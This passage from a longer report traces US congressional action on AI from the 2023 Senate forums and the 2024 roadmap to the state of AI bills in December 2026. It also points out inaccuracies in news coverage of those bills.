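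Miller lists only two senators, apart from the four hosts, who came to any part of that forum. The guests were not always a balanced group either. Labor unions supplied 13 of the 127 participants in the first seven forums. The 21 guests at the last forum, on national security, mostly came from technology and defense companies or had military and government backgrounds. Only two civil liberties groups and one union were represented. When companies urged the government to "make big bets on AI", the union's president objected that this meant billions of dollars of taxpayers' money.

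The forums did not themselves produce a bill. After the first forum, Schumer said that legislation should not take days or weeks, "nor should it be years". According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), Rounds said after the last forum that the group was looking at "five or six" bills, but he would not name them. He said it was now up to the committees.

### The roadmap of May 2024

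The four hosts published their conclusions five months later as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Their 31-page roadmap listed subjects and proposals for Senate committees to consider and had no legal force. It described the forums as a complement to committee hearings, a more modest role than Schumer had given them the year before.

The roadmap was most specific about money. It called for federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible", a figure the senators took from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They could not provide the money themselves, so they encouraged the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee to work toward it, and suggested emergency funding to close the gap. The spending priorities included the topics that led Bartz's two hearing reports. One item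 would help local election offices prepare for AI, and another, in a separate defense list, would fund work on biological and other weapons threats that AI could worsen.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was much more cautious about regulation. Its chapter on high-impact uses started from the view that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI. It wanted committees to look for gaps in those laws and, "if necessary", place "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses", such as testing or transparency. This was close to what Montgomery had requested at the May 2023 hearing, which was rules for particular uses and a large role for existing regulators. It was very different from the licensing agency that Altman had endorsed at the same hearing, or the one in the Blumenthal-Hawley framework.

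## Which AI bills did the reports cover, and what became law?

Congress enacted neither of the two bills in Bartz's report of 8 June 2023, and by early December 2026 it had passed no broad AI law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list dated June, includes only one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with sexual images published without consent. The list leaves out AI provisions that Congress put into larger acts, such as the yearly defense bill.

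| Proposal | Aim | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| TAG Act (2023) | Make federal agencies disclose their use of AI and hear appeals | Approved by a Senate committee; lapsed January 2025 |
| Global Technology Leadership Act (2023) | Set up an office to compare US technology with that of rivals | Sent to a Senate committee; lapsed January 2025 |
| S. 1993 (2023) | Remove Section 230 protection from generative AI | Blocked on the Senate floor; lapsed January 2025 |
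| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | License developers of certain AI systems | Published as an outline only |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Require federal testing of the most advanced models | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Make AI companies liable for harm | Introduced |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (2023, 2025) | Ban deceptive AI media about federal candidates | Reintroduced 2025 |
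| NO FAKES Act (2024, 2025) | Give people rights over their voice and likeness | Reintroduced 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act (2024, 2025) | Let victims sue over sexual deepfakes | Passed the Senate 13 January 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2024, 2025) | Punish publication of sexual images without consent and require their removal | Signed into law 19 May 2025 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft (2026) | Override state AI laws for three years | Draft published June 2026 |
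| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune bill (2026) | Make developers guard against catastrophic risks | Talks stalled September 2026 |

### The two bills of 8 June 2023

The Transparent Automated Governance (TAG) Act, sponsored by Senators Gary Peters, Mike Braun and James Lankford, would have required federal agencies to tell people when they were dealing with AI and to give them a way to appeal decisions made by AI. It would not have applied to private companies, such as a bank using AI to refuse a loan.

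Bartz wrote that people could appeal "any decisions made by AI", which was probably too broad. The bill's official title, as given on Congress Docket's bill-tracking page *TAG Act* (2023), refers to systems that interact with the public or make "critical decisions". A veteran refused benefits would have had a much better case for an appeal than someone a chatbot had sent to the wrong web page.

The report also wrongly says that senators introduced both bills on Thursday, 8 June. ProPublica's *S.1865* (2023) shows that they filed the TAG Act the day before. Peters chaired the committee that received it, and on 14 June the committee voted to send an amended version to the full Senate. The bill joined the Senate's calendar, the list of measures ready for debate, on 22 August, but the Senate did not take it up in the more than 16 months that remained. A House version was filed on 22 December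 2023 and referred to the Oversight Committee that day, which is the last entry in Congress Docket's *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023).

The other bill, from Michael Bennet, Mark Warner and Todd Young, would have created an Office of Global Competition Analysis. Bartz first described the office accurately, as a body to determine whether the United States was staying competitive, but later wrote that it would "seek to ensure" that the country stayed ahead in AI, which is a much bigger job. According to Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Young, Warner Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (2023), the new office would "assess" how the country compared with others in several technologies, including AI. The summary in Congress Docket's *Global Technology Leadership Act* (2023) also describes its work as evaluation. The bill went to the Commerce Committee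 on the day senators introduced it, and its record shows no later action. The record would not show it if Congress had moved the bill's text into a larger act.

Bartz reported that senators had introduced these bills and that lawmakers were "beginning to consider" new rules, but she did not say whether the bills were about to become law. The headline made a slightly stronger claim, that Congress would "consider" the bills. That wording probably came from Reuters and not from its clients, because the Investing.com copy, Reuters' *U.S. Congress to consider two new bills on artificial intelligence* (2023), has almost the same headline as the copy in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*.

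The Indian site Firstpost went much further the next day with *US set to pass framework regulations on AI* (Das, 2023). The article does not credit Reuters, but it is almost certainly based on Bartz's report. It presents the same facts in nearly the same order, ending with Schumer's three briefings, and describes Peters in the same words. It paraphrases the quotations from Braun and Bennet and adds no new fact about either bill. Nothing in Bartz's text supports the headline's "set to pass", and "framework regulations" is wrong because neither bill would have regulated a private AI developer.

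Bennet's earlier proposal for an AI task force, which Bartz covered in April, never became law either. By 2026 the disclosure idea had returned in a narrower form, in a House bill from Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Pete Sessions. The bill would require disclosure when federal officials publish content made or altered with generative AI. Steptoe lists it as introduced.

### Licensing and liability

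In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that combined the licensing Sam Altman had endorsed in May with Hawley's preferred approach, letting people sue over harm from AI. Companies would have needed a license to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To keep the license, they would have had to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents to an independent oversight body with the power to audit the companies. The senators did not turn the framework into a licensing bill before that Congress ended.

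They had already introduced part of it in June as S. 1993, which would have removed Section 230 as a defense for generative AI. The bill would not have created a new right to sue, so someone a chatbot had falsely called a criminal would still have needed an ordinary defamation claim.

It was also unclear whether the companies had this protection in the first place, since a chatbot arguably produces its own content. The Reuters headline said the bill "would end Section 230 immunity for generative AI", which assumed that the immunity existed. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected.

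The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, is the stronger liability proposal because it would create the missing right to sue. According to Steptoe, people and businesses could sue in federal court over harm from an AI system, and both the developer and the company deploying it could be liable. If a hospital's software missed a tumor, for example, the patient could have a claim against the software's maker, the hospital or both, depending on who was at fault. Foreign developers would have to name someone in the United States to receive court papers.

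Republicans are divided on this. A bill from Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead give certain developers immunity from civil suits if they met set conditions. Neither bill had left committee when Steptoe updated its list.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to testing the same month with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already work on nuclear weapons, run an evaluation program for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a model, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. This is close to licensing, but developers would mainly have to submit to the tests and hand over information. The bill leaves the design of permanent oversight for later.

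A year later, in mid-September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on "their AI bill", presumably this one. They also sponsor the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and children, which would require age checks.

### Deepfakes

Bartz covered deepfakes more than most AI subjects. Congress has addressed deepfakes about elections, imitations of artists and sexual images in separate bills, and only a bill on sexual images has become law.

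Lawmakers first proposed labels for AI content in elections, as in the political advertising bill that Bartz and Krystal Hu mentioned in July 2023. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Amy Klobuchar and Hawley introduced with two colleagues that September, would ban distributing materially deceptive AI audio or video about federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. A ban does more than a label to keep a fake from spreading, but it is harder to defend in court because political speech has strong constitutional protection. The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill in May 2024, but the full Senate never passed it. Steptoe lists the 2025 version as introduced.

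The NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and appearance, so a singer could act against a convincing imitation even if nobody believed it was real. Chris Coons, a Democrat, leads the bill in the Senate, and Marsha Blackburn is a co-sponsor. It would not settle the question she put to Altman in 2023 about training AI on copyrighted songs. The bill had not passed either chamber by June 2026.

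The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had a much narrower aim, became law. Cruz and Klobuchar first introduced it in 2024, and the Senate passed it that December, too late for the House to act. They reintroduced it in the new Congress. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May.

The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether real photographs or AI fakes. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Steptoe says the law took effect on the day it was signed. That is correct for the criminal ban, but platforms had another year to set up a removal process. Civil liberties groups objected that the deadline would push platforms to delete lawful images without checking. Supporters answered that a slower process would do little to help victims, since copies spread within hours.

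It is the closest thing to an AI law that Congress has passed since ChatGPT appeared. It imposes duties on people who publish the images and on platforms that host them, but not on companies merely for building image generators. This helps explain why it passed so easily. It required no new agency or agreement on how dangerous AI is, and hardly anyone in Congress wanted to defend the conduct it punished.

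The DEFIANCE Act would let victims seek damages in court from people who knowingly make or distribute sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but it lapsed without a House vote. The Senate passed it again on 13 January 2026, and Steptoe had recorded no House vote by June. The bill will lapse again if the House does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The fight over state laws

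From 2025, the largest dispute was over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules into that year's main tax and spending bill. The Senate version used federal broadband money to press states to comply. Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, agreed on a shorter ban with Blackburn, who wanted exceptions for artists and children. She then withdrew her support and moved to delete the provision, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

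The vote removed one version of the ban from one bill, and there was much less opposition than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to delete the provision after his deal collapsed, as did other senators who favored pre-emption.

Within five months, Republicans tried again to pre-empt state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order cannot override state law by itself, so supporters of pre-emption still needed Congress. Democrats introduced bills in both chambers to repeal the order, and Michael Baumgartner, a House Republican, proposed another temporary moratorium on some state laws. Steptoe lists all of these bills as introduced only.

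Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a compromise. Their draft would override state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that it would also write existing federal AI programs into law. The time limit was a concession, because states would get their powers back unless Congress acted again. But state protections would stop at once, and the value of the compromise depended on how much the federal government did in the meantime. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

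Six days later, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft. Some Democrats wanted to compromise with Republicans, while others wanted sweeping regulation. The party had already set up a panel that included Ted Lieu to choose AI policies in case it won the House in November. That gave Democrats a reason not to settle for a bill written under a Republican majority.

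### The position in December 2026

In September 2026 the Senate briefly seemed close to a bill on the most severe AI risks. A researcher leaving Anthropic had warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Klobuchar, Cruz and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, were working on legislation that her sources considered the only viable option before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats".

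The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", which would require AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a plan that would let the commerce secretary ask a company to prove it was taking such steps. This duty alone would be weaker than a license, because a company would not need approval before every release. But the draft also included the power to block unsafe models, which would make the plan more like a license.

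Reuters relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist for these details, and the text was not public. Headlines could again mislead readers about how far the proposal had progressed. India's *Deccan Chronicle* called it a "pact", and Stan's article, based on the Reuters report, called it a "Senate AI bill" before any senator had filed a bill.

Other lawmakers wanted stricter rules. Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned and not to wait for a perfect policy. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow.

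By 16 September, the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that most members were leaving town that week until after the elections, and that House leaders disagreed on whether Congress should regulate at all. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said AI companies did not need the government to tell them to slow down, while Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act immediately.

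By the end of the month, the Senate talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Thune's involvement had made the bill look unusually strong, since the majority leader largely controls what reaches the Senate floor, but Cruz and Klobuchar still had to agree on a text.

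According to Steptoe's tracker, the House had meanwhile passed more modest bills on AI training for small businesses and on yearly assessments of how terrorists might use generative AI. Only one of the 23 bills that the firm listed as restrictions on developers and deployers had passed either chamber. That bill, a package on children's online safety, includes rules for chatbots, such as a duty to tell minors that they are not talking to a person. The tracker dates the House vote on it 29 June, almost two weeks after the tracker's own "last updated" date, so one of the two dates must be wrong.

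Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating the best way to set guardrails. Democrats argued that the rapid growth of AI demanded action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint House-Senate committee modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Two House Democrats and a Republican are also forming a caucus on AI safety.

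A committee or caucus could speed up drafting, but Democrats will still need Republican support because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump can also veto any bill Congress passes. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative, doubted that Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it", citing the money that technology companies put into campaigns.
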